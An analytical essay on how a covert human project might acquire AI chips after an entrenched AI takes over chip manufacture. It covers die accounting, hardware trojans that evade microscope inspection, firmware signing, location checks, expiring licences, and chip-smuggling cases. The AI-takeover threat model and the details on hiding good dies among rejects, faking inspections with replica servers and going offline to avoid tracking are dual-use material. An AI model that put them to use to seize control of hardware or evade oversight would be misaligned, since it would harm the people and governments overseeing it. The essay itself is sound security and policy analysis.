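People outside the fab do not even know how many wafers it produces. Epoch AI estimates the number by dividing TSMC's published revenue for each node by an assumed price per wafer. For 3 nm in 2025, it estimates about 1.28 million wafers, while SemiAnalysis estimates about 1.19 million. The estimates differ by 4% to 13% depending on the quarter. Epoch AI reasonably calls them broadly consistent, but neither is precise enough to reveal a 1% gap.

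An inspector comparing wafers with sales also has to allow for the roughly ten weeks between a wafer leaving the fab and the finished accelerators reaching a buyer. At 5 million chips a year, misjudging that delay by one week shifts the count by 96,000 chips. Unsold stock can shift it more. Nvidia reportedly held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025.

An operator does not need to estimate any of this, because the test equipment records whether each die on each wafer works. Every good die should later turn up in a package with a serial number, and if one doesn't, the operator knows which die is missing and where it was last recorded. Someone who sees only totals would have to decide whether a slightly low yield is suspicious. If each die failed independently, chance would move the annual total by only about 1,200 dies, but defects cluster and processes drift, so a 1% dip could easily have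 an innocent cause.

The adversary could also compare counts from different companies. A bare die is useless without memory and packaging, so 50,000 missing dies are a threat only if somebody also obtains 50,000 sets of HBM and has the dies and memory packaged together. A thief who hid the theft of dies from TSMC's processing line would still have to hide the loss of memory made by SK Hynix. The thief could avoid this problem by waiting until after packaging and recording good accelerators as failures, because each recorded failure would account for both a die and its memory. But far fewer parts fail at that stage, so extra failures would be easier to notice.

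Counting good dies would not reveal wafers that were never recorded. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, considers three ways to make chips secretly: under-reporting the output of known machines, running undeclared machines inside a known fab, and building an undeclared fab. To detect under-reporting, he suggests instruments on the machines or their power supply, checks on material purchases, and continuous monitoring of what leaves the site. Inspectors could find undeclared machines by comparing the building with its plans and monitoring what the fab buys. To find secret fabs, he relies on intelligence agencies, suppliers' sales records, and inspections of suspicious sites.

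### Does control hold when a few chips are enough?

Koopmanschap and Barten ask which parts of treaty enforcement stop working first as the computing power needed for a violation falls. They call the point at which a measure stops working its "enforcement breaking point". In their system for new chips, officials track every chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Officials normally refuse any transfer of chips or chipmaking equipment outside the system, and they halt production at any fab whose output they can't track.

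Koopmanschap and Barten judge that there is no particular cluster size at which tracking and transfer controls stop working, because both apply to each chip separately. A violator who needs 1,000 chips has to get each one past the same checks as a violator who needs a million. They concede, however, that stealing enough chips in transit becomes easier when fewer are needed.

Fab controls weaken because a project with modest needs could use a smaller, simpler fab, which it might eventually be able to build in secret. That fab would still be bigger and easier to find than the data centre that used its chips, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden data centres to fail before fab controls do.

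Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but had identified the facilities that house only 15% of the total. Of the 4.5 million chips it had not traced to a company, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Electricity records become less useful as sites shrink. They cite estimates that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100e.

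*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also favours tracking chips over looking for data centres, partly because developers are learning to train one model across many small sites.

The history of nuclear inspections partly supports this view. Baker found no known case of a state diverting a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive international safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency investigated undeclared facilities in four countries. In three of them, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies, and in the fourth, Iraq, it had exceptional powers after the Gulf War. Inspectors have apparently accounted well for the material they knew about but struggled to discover undeclared facilities, although a successful diversion might also have stayed secret.

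Still, the claim that control of new chips does not depend on the size of the violation is too strong unless tracking is perfect. If the system misses a fraction e of N chips a year, then after T years

missing chips = e × N × T.

If production runs at 5 million chips a year for five years, a project that needs a million chips can succeed only if the tracking system misses 4% of the total, while one that needs 10,000 can succeed if it misses 0.04%. The system therefore has to be more accurate when a project needs fewer chips, even if no individual check gets harder. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that officials implement the measures successfully, so they do not estimate how many chips the system would miss. An entrenched AI that read every test result might keep the error small enough, but a group of governments relying on company reports would have more trouble.

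### If people still run the fabs

An adversary that depended on human staff would have to worry about false records, because some technicians might sympathise with the project and others might take bribes. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that governments could get companies to falsify chip records in a treaty scenario. It still predicts that a chip census would reduce uncounted computing power to roughly the level of other marginal sources, such as consumer chips.

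Inspections can also be faked. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, including an executive and another senior employee, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites the indictment as a warning about forged on-site inspections. It advises inspectors to check that equipment runs and to check the serial-number labels for signs of tampering. The alleged scheme involved finished servers, though, and fabs keep much more detailed records.

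The simplest way for staff to hide good dies inside a fab would be to record them as failures. In the example of 5 million chips a year, about 2.2 million dies fail, so 50,000 good ones would make up about 2% of the reject pile. The adversary could catch this by retesting a random sample. If a fraction f of the rejects are good, the chance that n retests miss all of them is (1 − f)ⁿ, so about 200 retests would give a 99% chance of finding at least one. If staff had hidden only 10,000 dies, the adversary would need about 1,000 retests, which is very few for a fab this large. If staff had already removed the good dies, the pile would contain fewer dies than recorded, unless they had replaced them with other scrap.

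Hiding complete accelerators among failed packages would be more useful to the project but riskier for the staff. About 155,000 packages would genuinely fail in a year, so 50,000 working ones recorded as failures would make up about a quarter of the total. Retesting 17 packages chosen at random from that total would give a 99% chance of finding at least one that works.

These odds assume that the adversary chooses the samples and reads the test equipment directly. If the same technicians choose the samples and report the results, the second test is no more trustworthy than the first. To defeat independent sensors as well, the conspirators would need accomplices in production, purchasing and site security. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that whistleblower programmes depend on the number of accomplices and their continued loyalty, and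 that interviews depend on how well the accomplices can lie. A large conspiracy would be hard to keep secret, especially if an AI far better than any human interrogator questioned its members regularly.

Taking genuine rejects might be safer than falsifying tests. A die that fails the seller's test may still have many working parts, and retesting it would match the records. The staff would only have to falsely report destroying it. Baker suggests that inspectors attend the destruction of chips and leave surveillance equipment running, or that rules keep discarded chips in storage until they are obsolete. If the adversary neglected this, a few people handling scrap could perhaps collect thousands of partly working dies, but they would still need memory and packaging for each one.

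## Chips the adversary can alter, track or disable

A covert project that acquires new accelerators has to trust chips that its adversary made. The adversary could have hidden something in the circuit or in the firmware, the built-in software that starts and manages a chip. It could also have made the chips report their location, or stop working unless they regularly receive permission to run. Keeping the chips off every network would block only some of these measures.

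| Power | What the adversary needs | Effect on a chip that never goes online |
|---|---|---|
| Altered circuit (hardware trojan) | Control of the design, the masks or the fab, and usually a trigger | Can corrupt or disable the chip if the trigger is internal or arrives with data |
| Altered firmware | The maker's signing keys and a way to install the firmware | The factory version still runs, but the adversary can't change it later |
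| Location reporting | A network link and software that replies | None |
| Remote switch | A network link | None |
| Expiring licence | A circuit or firmware that checks for a current permit | Stops the chip when the permit runs out |

### Hidden changes to the circuit

A hardware trojan usually has two parts, a trigger that detects some rare condition and a payload that does the damage. Software updates can't remove a trojan, because it is part of the silicon.

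The subtlest hardware trojans leave a chip's wiring unchanged and alter its dopants, the impurities that make silicon conduct. *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014), which extends work presented in 2013, describes how changing the dopants in a chosen transistor can fix a signal permanently at 0 or 1. The researchers tried this on Intel's design for the random number generator in its Ivy Bridge processors, and on part of an encryption circuit. According to Threatpost's *Researchers develop undetectable hardware trojans*, they claimed that the change resists optical inspection and comparison with a known good chip. Computers use random numbers to make encryption keys, so a weakened generator could let the adversary guess the keys to any message it intercepted.

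Because dopant trojans only modify existing transistors, it is hard to give them an elaborate trigger. Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in *A2*, point out that this makes them easier to find by ordinary testing, since the fault is more likely to show up during the test. Their own design adds a tiny circuit with a much better trigger, which works by storing electric charge. Each time a chosen wire switches, a small capacitor shares its charge with a larger one and raises the larger one's voltage by

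ΔV = C₁ × (V_supply − V₀) ÷ (C₁ + C₂),

where C₁ and C₂ are the sizes of the small and large capacitors and V₀ is the voltage already on the large one. If C₁ is a ninth of C₂, seven switches in quick succession bring the large capacitor to just over half the supply voltage. The charge leaks away within microseconds, so occasional switching has no effect. When the voltage passes a threshold, the circuit changes the bit that separates ordinary programs from those with full control of the processor.

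Yang and colleagues added this circuit to the OR1200, a simple open-source processor, and had the chip fabricated at 65 nm. The trojan took up less than 0.08% of the chip's area. It worked on all ten chips they tested, at six temperatures from −25 °C to 100 °C, and none of five ordinary benchmark programs set it off. Measuring the chip's power consumption would not have revealed it either. In simulation, the trigger drew at most half a microwatt, while the processor's consumption varied by about 7,000 microwatts between programs.

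An accelerator is far more complicated than an OR1200, which makes it harder for an attacker to find suitable wires from the layout alone. An adversary that controlled the designer as well as the fab would not have this problem, but it would have to get the trigger to a chip that is never online. Yang and colleagues set off their trojan by running a specially written program. A covert project would not knowingly run such a program, but it might import software, model weights or training data made after the takeover, with a trigger hidden in them. A trojan that counted operations and stopped the chip after a set number would not need a message from outside.

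Becker and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had yet reported a hardware trojan in practice. Researchers have shown that trojans work in the laboratory, but there is little evidence of how well they would work in millions of commercial chips. Such small circuits are useful mainly to a fab that must hide its changes from a customer who holds the original design, so an adversary that wrote the design would have less need for them.

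### Looking for trojans with an electron microscope

In 2023, Puschner and colleagues published a test of how well inspectors can find such changes. They had four chips made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm, with a few cells (small ready-made circuits) in each replaced by others. The team photographed the chips from the back with a scanning electron microscope and compared the images with the design files. They found every replacement at 90, 65 and 40 nm but missed some at 28 nm, where most of the false alarms also occurred.

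Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the images to find out whether poor image quality had caused the misses. They reduced each type of cell to the positions of its vias, the vertical metal connections that appear as bright spots, by combining images of 50 copies. They then compared cells of equal width that do different jobs:

similarity = vias that match ÷ all vias in the two cells.

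If 12 of 16 vias match, the similarity is 0.75. At 1, the two patterns are identical.

| Process node | Average similarity | Pairs with identical patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0.35 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 0.37 | 0 |
| 40 nm | 0.37 | 1 |
| 28 nm | 0.50 | 5 |

Dorschel and colleagues' method found all the replacements in Puschner and colleagues' original test, though with many more false alarms at 65 nm. Puschner and colleagues had chosen those replacements at random, but a knowledgeable attacker would choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues therefore simulated swaps between the most similar cells. At 28 nm, their method missed most swaps within the five identical pairs. At 65 nm, it missed up to about a fifth of the swaps for eight of the ten most similar pairs, and about half for the other two.

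Dorschel and colleagues designed, but did not manufacture, a processor in which just two swaps at 28 nm, or three at 65 nm, are enough to give every program full privileges. As a defence, they designed the chip without the nine cell types that make up the identical pairs at 28 nm, which increased its area by only 0.013%.

They predict that cells will be even harder to tell apart at finer nodes. The prediction is plausible because tighter packing forces cells into more regular patterns, but it rests on a single 28 nm cell library. The H100 is a 5 nm-class chip, several generations beyond anything in the dataset.

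This kind of inspection needs a design file that the inspector trusts. A covert project that had obtained H100s wouldn't have Nvidia's files. It could use an H100 made before the takeover as a reference for H100s made later, but it would have no reference for a model the adversary had designed.

Inspection also destroys the sample. Inspecting one chip can provide evidence about others made with the same masks, but the adversary could keep a second set of masks for buyers it distrusts. X-ray imaging would leave the chip intact, but at high resolution it has so far required a particle accelerator.

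Dorschel and colleagues considered only attackers who swap one standard cell for another, and they think no practical defence exists against a fab that can change anything. Some microscope techniques can reveal altered dopants, but applying them to a whole chip would be costly. *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2018) proposes an on-chip detector for trojans like A2, but it wouldn't help much if the adversary also made the detector. The research is therefore most useful to a project that designs its own chips and has them made by a fab it doesn't fully trust.

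### Firmware and drivers

Firmware is easier to alter than a circuit. The adversary could write a different version for each customer without paying for new masks, and could load it just before delivery. The firmware could slow a chip down, corrupt its results or stop it on a certain date, all without a network link.

Makers normally sign their firmware with a secret digital key, and the chip rejects any version without a valid signature. This protects owners from ordinary attackers, but an adversary that controlled the maker would hold the key. The project could not run its own clean firmware on the chip, because it would not have the key to sign it.

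Existing integrity checks would not help either. Nvidia has a cryptographic service that confirms that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. The service compares the chip with reference records that Nvidia supplies. If the adversary supplied those records, its own firmware would pass.

Drivers, the programs through which a computer controls its accelerators, are less of a problem. They run on the host computer, so the project can install a version of its choice and keep it. But the project would need a driver from before the takeover, and a new model of accelerator may not work with one that old.

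### Location reporting

A chip can prove roughly where it is by replying quickly to a message. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so

maximum distance from the server = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2.

A reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 100 km away. Delays along the route can only make a chip look farther away than it is. If the chip signs each reply with a secret key stored inside it, a different device can't easily answer in its place.

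Nvidia's location software measures network delay and does not use GPS, according to The Decoder. It is part of Fleet Intelligence, a tool that helps owners monitor their accelerators. Nvidia introduced the tool as an optional service, with a program customers install themselves. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require non-US neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) to use the tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

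The system covers more than 100,000 accelerators, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, but that is only about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the count that Koopmanschap and Barten used. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which leaves an area of some 3,200 square kilometres. A check could reveal which city a chip is in, but the adversary would need electricity records or a search to find the building.

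A covert project could avoid all of this by staying offline. But if every other owner had to report, the adversary could list the chips that had gone offline, and the project's might attract attention. Suppose that 1% of 20 million chips went offline each year because of faults, storage or lost connections. The project's 10,000 chips would then be hidden among 200,000 others. The adversary could visit the last known location of each chip on the list, or start with the places where many had gone offline together.

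### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require chipmakers to provide some form of tracking. After a series of smuggling cases, members of Congress introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in both chambers in May 2025. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs approved its version on 26 March 2026, 42 to 0 according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), that version would require exporters to adopt security mechanisms, which might be on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers.

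The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that, according to unnamed sources, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

Chipmakers have disagreed, at least in public, about whether tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could track chips, though never in writing. Foster has an interest in saying so, but Nvidia's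 decision to require its own location tool supports his account.

The choice of mechanism would matter a great deal to a covert project. Audits and attestations add nothing to the chip, although an adversary that took over the chipmaker would get the records. Location trackers could put a working reporting system in every exported accelerator, and the adversary would get that system as well.

The project could also exploit weaknesses in audits if humans still ran them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the committee's text mentions "periodic" inspections but doesn't require surprise ones, so an owner could move chips before the inspectors arrive. The Congressional Budget Office expects the law to create work for only about ten extra full-time government employees, whereas an entrenched AI could put far more effort into auditing.

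### Remote switches and expiring licences

A remote switch disables a chip when a command arrives. A covert project could defeat it simply by keeping the chip offline, where the command can't reach it. A licence instead stops the chip unless permission arrives.

Under such a licence, the chip might produce a request containing its identity number and a fresh random number. The licensing authority would sign a permit for that request with a secret key. The chip would check the signature, run for a fixed time or number of operations, then stop until it received a new permit. Someone could carry the request and permit on a memory stick, so the system would not need a network. If the chip counted operations instead of time, it would not need a reliable clock, which an owner might try to tamper with.

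Stolen chips would still be useful until their permits ran out. With permits lasting 90 days, 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.8 million s ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is more than GPT-4's training run took. Matching Grok 4's run in the same time would take about 160,000 chips. The project would also have nothing left to run its model on once the permits expired. An adversary worried about theft would therefore choose short permits, though it would have to issue more of them to its own data centres.

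Researchers have proposed building controls of this kind, such as flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, into accelerators so that governments could enforce agreements on AI. When Nvidia introduced its fleet software, it said that its accelerators have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, an accelerator Nvidia had designed to comply with US export limits. According to TechInformed, the alleged risks included tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone control or access them remotely.

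The allegation is not evidence that the H20 contains a switch, and Nvidia has a strong commercial interest in denying it. Outsiders would find it hard to settle the matter by taking an H20 apart, because they would have no design file to compare it with. They could monitor a chip's network traffic, but a switch might send nothing until it received its command. Nvidia's denial also gives little assurance about later software, since a firmware or driver update could disable an existing chip even without a switch in the circuit.

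### Why older chips deserve more trust

The adversary can't alter circuits fabricated before it took over, so chips from before the takeover should be free of its trojans, and their owners would not have to destroy samples to check. If Nvidia's denial is accurate, its chips produced up to 2025 also have no built-in tracker or kill switch. This is a strong reason to prefer older accelerators, especially since many millions exist.

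However, the date of the takeover may be hard to determine. An accelerator takes years to design, and an AI that later became entrenched might have helped to design or test chips while people still trusted it. The oldest chips carry the least risk of this, but they are also the slowest. A chip that left the fab just after the takeover may well be clean, because the fab would probably still have been using the old masks. The project could not count on that, since the adversary might have replaced them immediately.

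Older chips could also have become unsafe since they were made. An accelerator that stayed online after the takeover may have received firmware from the adversary, perhaps through an automatic update that its owner never noticed. Reinstalling an old version might not work, because some chips block earlier firmware, and malicious firmware could falsely indicate that the reinstallation had succeeded. A more reliable check would be to read the firmware's memory chip with separate equipment and compare the contents with a clean copy, if someone had kept one.

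The best candidates would be accelerators that their owners had disconnected before the takeover and not updated since. In a 2024 licence agreement, Nvidia lets customers decline updates but warns that skipping them may cause operating and compatibility problems. These problems would matter less to a project that also froze the rest of its software. The project would miss later security fixes, but attackers would have few ways to exploit the unpatched flaws while the machines stayed offline.

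A project with too few trusted chips could use newer ones for part of the work. It could repeat a random 1% of the training steps on old accelerators and compare the results, allowing for small differences in rounding. This would soon expose a new chip that regularly returned wrong results. It wouldn't reveal a trojan that hadn't yet been triggered, so the project would also need regular backups of the model and enough old chips to continue if the new ones stopped working.

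## Diverting new chips: the evidence from export controls

A covert project that could not find enough accelerators made before the takeover might want new ones for at least part of its work, and would have to get them out of an industry that its adversary runs. The best evidence on whether this is possible comes from China, where buyers have obtained large numbers of accelerators that US law forbids companies to sell them.

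The US Department of Commerce began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants export licences and enforces the rules with a modest staff and budget. Moving chips out of authorised sales channels to a forbidden buyer is called diversion.

### Estimating a hidden trade

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling into China. Its median is a total of 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, measured by 8-bit speed, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's. Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a user in China, so Epoch AI estimated the flow separately at each end.

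At the supply end, the researchers collected public allegations from 2024 and 2025, mostly in indictments and investigative journalism. They left out attempts known to have failed. The allegations add up to about 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up almost 90% of this: servers from Super Micro (141,000 H100e) and chips missing from the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed (111,000 H100e). The other ten cases range from six chips, in a case involving a college student, to 10,000.

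Epoch AI then allowed for false or exaggerated allegations, for chips that never reached China, and for schemes that nobody has discovered. In simplified form,

smuggled H100e = alleged H100e × share that reached China × accuracy of the reports ÷ share of smuggling detected.

For Super Micro, Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the servers reached China. For Megaspeed, it allowed anything from none of the missing chips to all of them. Taking the middle of both ranges reduces the total to about 190,000 H100e, and Epoch AI's median of 80% for accuracy reduces it to about 153,000. The median detection rate is about 25%, so

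153,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e.

Epoch AI's own simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, has a median of about 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The detection rate affects the result more than any other input, but it is mostly a guess. Epoch AI gives a range of 10% to 80%, although a note to the same estimate gives 10% to 60%. Raising the rate from 10% to 80% lowers the result from 1.5 million to 190,000 H100e, almost the full width of the interval. For the median, Epoch AI drew on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that these are better comparisons than drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often reconstruct earlier sales.

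At the Chinese end, Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips by multiplying the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The geometric means of those ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips per vendor, which gives about 118,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, which raises the total to about 144,000.

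For 2025, the resale method used a wider range of vendors and allowed for larger volumes from April to July. During those months, the United States restricted Nvidia's H20, which had been legal to sell in China, and smuggling became more profitable. The method gives a median of about 700,000 H100 equivalents for the whole period, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI reached its final figure by averaging the two simulations, with more weight on diversion. Averaging produces a narrower interval than either method gives alone, which is reasonable if their errors are independent. But the errors may be correlated, because both methods depend heavily on the same investigative journalism and five of the cases appear in both sets of evidence. The published interval is therefore probably somewhat too narrow.

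### Other estimates

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an earlier estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Its median for 2024 is about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The model has two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers. In the other, real cloud companies act as fronts, buying in bulk and sending on part of what they receive. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, used the CNAS estimate as the starting point for its own estimate for 2025. The medians below are from Epoch AI's comparison.

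| | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips in 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e in 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| H100e in 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e in both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI's chip counts are 24% to 30% higher than the others, but its totals in H100e are 54% higher in both years. The extra difference comes from assumptions about which chips people smuggled. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed that about 83% were from the H100's generation, while CNAS assumed about 67%, with more of the older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed that about half were from Nvidia's newer B200 generation. This is at least plausible, since the Super Micro indictment and the Financial Times both describe smuggling of B200s that year.

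The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS model, and Epoch AI took its ranges for vendors in 2024 from CNAS. CNAS also ran a cruder check using 132 listings for restricted chips that it found on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock that sellers claimed to have implied around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable.

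Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, had forecast far less smuggling. They predicted that people with links to the Chinese state could smuggle about 5,500 advanced chips in 2025 if they tried to do so on a large scale. Their 95% interval was 150 to 200,000 chips, and both later medians for that year are above its upper bound. They based the forecast partly on a general sense that large-scale smuggling is harder than it looks. They equated 200,000 chips with about 4% of controlled chips produced, so their central forecast was about one chip in 900.

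A covert project seeking 10,000 H100e would need only about 1.5% of the smuggled computing power that Epoch AI thinks reached China. An adversary facing the same smugglers would have to stop more than 98% of the trade to keep the total leak below that amount. The project would need a lot of money, however. One accused smuggler's 5,600 H100s cost about $25,000 each at the manufacturer's price, while a broker arranged an order of 2,400 in China for $120 million, or $50,000 each. At those prices, 10,000 chips would cost $250 million to $500 million.

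### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker with conspiring to divert the company's servers. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that the men directed a company in Southeast Asia to order servers and pose as their final user. That company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025.

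Super Micro's compliance staff audited the buyer in August 2025. According to the indictment, the defendants had already sent the real servers to China and filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas. They allegedly reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection.

The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty to four counts, according to The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The co-founder denies the charges, and the court had set his trial for 2 November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. The manager was still a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself, and the company denies knowing about the scheme.

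The Department of Justice did not explain in its announcement how investigators first noticed the scheme. Investigators seem to have had suspicions for some time before the arrests, since Epoch AI notes that BIS put a hold on shipments to the Southeast Asian company long before the indictment. According to the indictment, the conspiracy began around October 2023, and the conspirators were still deceiving inspectors in December 2025.

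If the allegations are true, the inspectors looked at boxes and labels, and asking to see the servers running would have exposed the replicas. An adversary could ask this of every buyer and could also use the location checks described earlier.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed's filings show that its revenue rose from zero in 2023 to $294 million in 2024 and its assets from $33 million to $3 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). Epoch AI quotes journalists' findings that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. But the servers Nvidia catalogued at Megaspeed's sites were equivalent to only about 86,000 chips.

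The missing 50,000 could be in storage or at sites Nvidia did not visit. The Wall Street Journal reported that some of Megaspeed's servers went to a company in Shanghai in violation of US export controls, according to ETV Bharat's *Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed* (2026). Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with the controls.

The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for diversion, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. The department asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal no-sell list the next month. US and Singaporean officials also inspected Megaspeed in person that June, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed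 investigation*.

The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List, an export blacklist, until 23 November 2026, after lawmakers and the Treasury Secretary had criticised the delay, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The rule cites a "significant risk" that Megaspeed and six other companies are or will become involved in diversion but, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes, contains no finding that diversion took place. A criminal investigation continues.

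### TSMC's dies and Huawei

Diversion can also begin at the fab, as when Huawei obtained AI dies that TSMC had made for another customer. In October 2024, TSMC said it had alerted the US government to a possible violation of the export controls, according to a Reuters report that CNAS cites. In April 2025, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the US investigation could end in a fine of $1 billion or more.

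None of the cases in Epoch AI's count involves these dies. CNAS treats Huawei's accelerators as a separate source of computing power for China, whether TSMC or the Chinese fab SMIC made the dies.

Huawei could use bare dies because it is a large chip designer with its own accelerator products and suppliers. A covert project would have neither, so this route would suit it badly even if the adversary failed to recognise an accelerator from its layout.

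### Smaller schemes

Singapore's case against the Aperia group of companies started with an anonymous tip about servers going to Malaysia and possibly further. In November 2026, prosecutors charged a fifth person (Tan, 2026, *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*). The new charges involve 917 servers that two companies bought from Aperia in 41 transactions, according to HeadTopics' *Singapore charges fifth person in Nvidia chips fraud case*. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

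In Texas, Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in a case involving $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Prosecutors described the company as a shell with virtually no assets, funded by more than $50 million in transfers from companies and people with ties to China, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Prosecutors also said they had stopped about $100 million worth of chips from leaving the country.

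C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched public records for traces of smaller flows. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments, together worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At the universities' average price of about $30,000 per chip, those shipments would contain around 440 chips.

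C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. Even so, a project relying on purchases of this size would need a great many of them to collect 10,000 chips. Most of the known volume moved through companies that could plausibly order thousands of chips at a time, though large schemes may be easier to discover than small ones, in which case the public record overstates their share.

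### Five conditions behind the trade

Smugglers could hide their orders among the very large number of legal ones. Grunewald and Aird ranked demand for AI chips first among the features that make a country suitable for buying them unnoticed, ahead of weak rule of law and a government friendly to China. Megaspeed told Nvidia that its main customer was the Chinese company Alibaba, then joined Nvidia's cloud partner programme, which gave it priority access to the latest chips. Its cloud business was a believable reason to order a lot of hardware, and at least part of that business was legal.

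A covert project would have less of this cover if the adversary let people buy fewer new accelerators. The project's 10,000 would be 0.1% of sales if the adversary sold people 10 million a year, but 10% if it sold them 100,000. In the easier case, where the adversary controls only leading-edge production, it might have to keep supplying human companies to avoid provoking them. In the main case, where it also runs distribution, it could keep most new chips for itself and sell people computing services instead.

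The large number of resellers also made diversion easier. Journalists writing about the Chinese market in 2024 counted between 70 and 100 distributors, some of which sold only a few dozen chips a month. The record of who owns a chip can end at any resale. In the easier case, humans still control resale, so this advantage remains, although the adversary could refuse to supply distributors that would not share their sales records. In the main case, the adversary could sell directly to final users. Owners might still trade chips among themselves, but they would have to explain any missing chips if the adversary asked to see them.

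BIS has had few resources for finding these trades. CNAS estimated that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, compared with BIS's annual budget of $55 million for enforcing export controls on chips and many other goods.

This condition would largely disappear in both cases. An entrenched AI could assign a copy of itself to check each order against the buyer's finances, premises and electricity supply. In the easier case, it would still lack the resellers' records and have no right to enter their warehouses. Physical visits would also remain a weakness wherever the AI depended on human inspectors.

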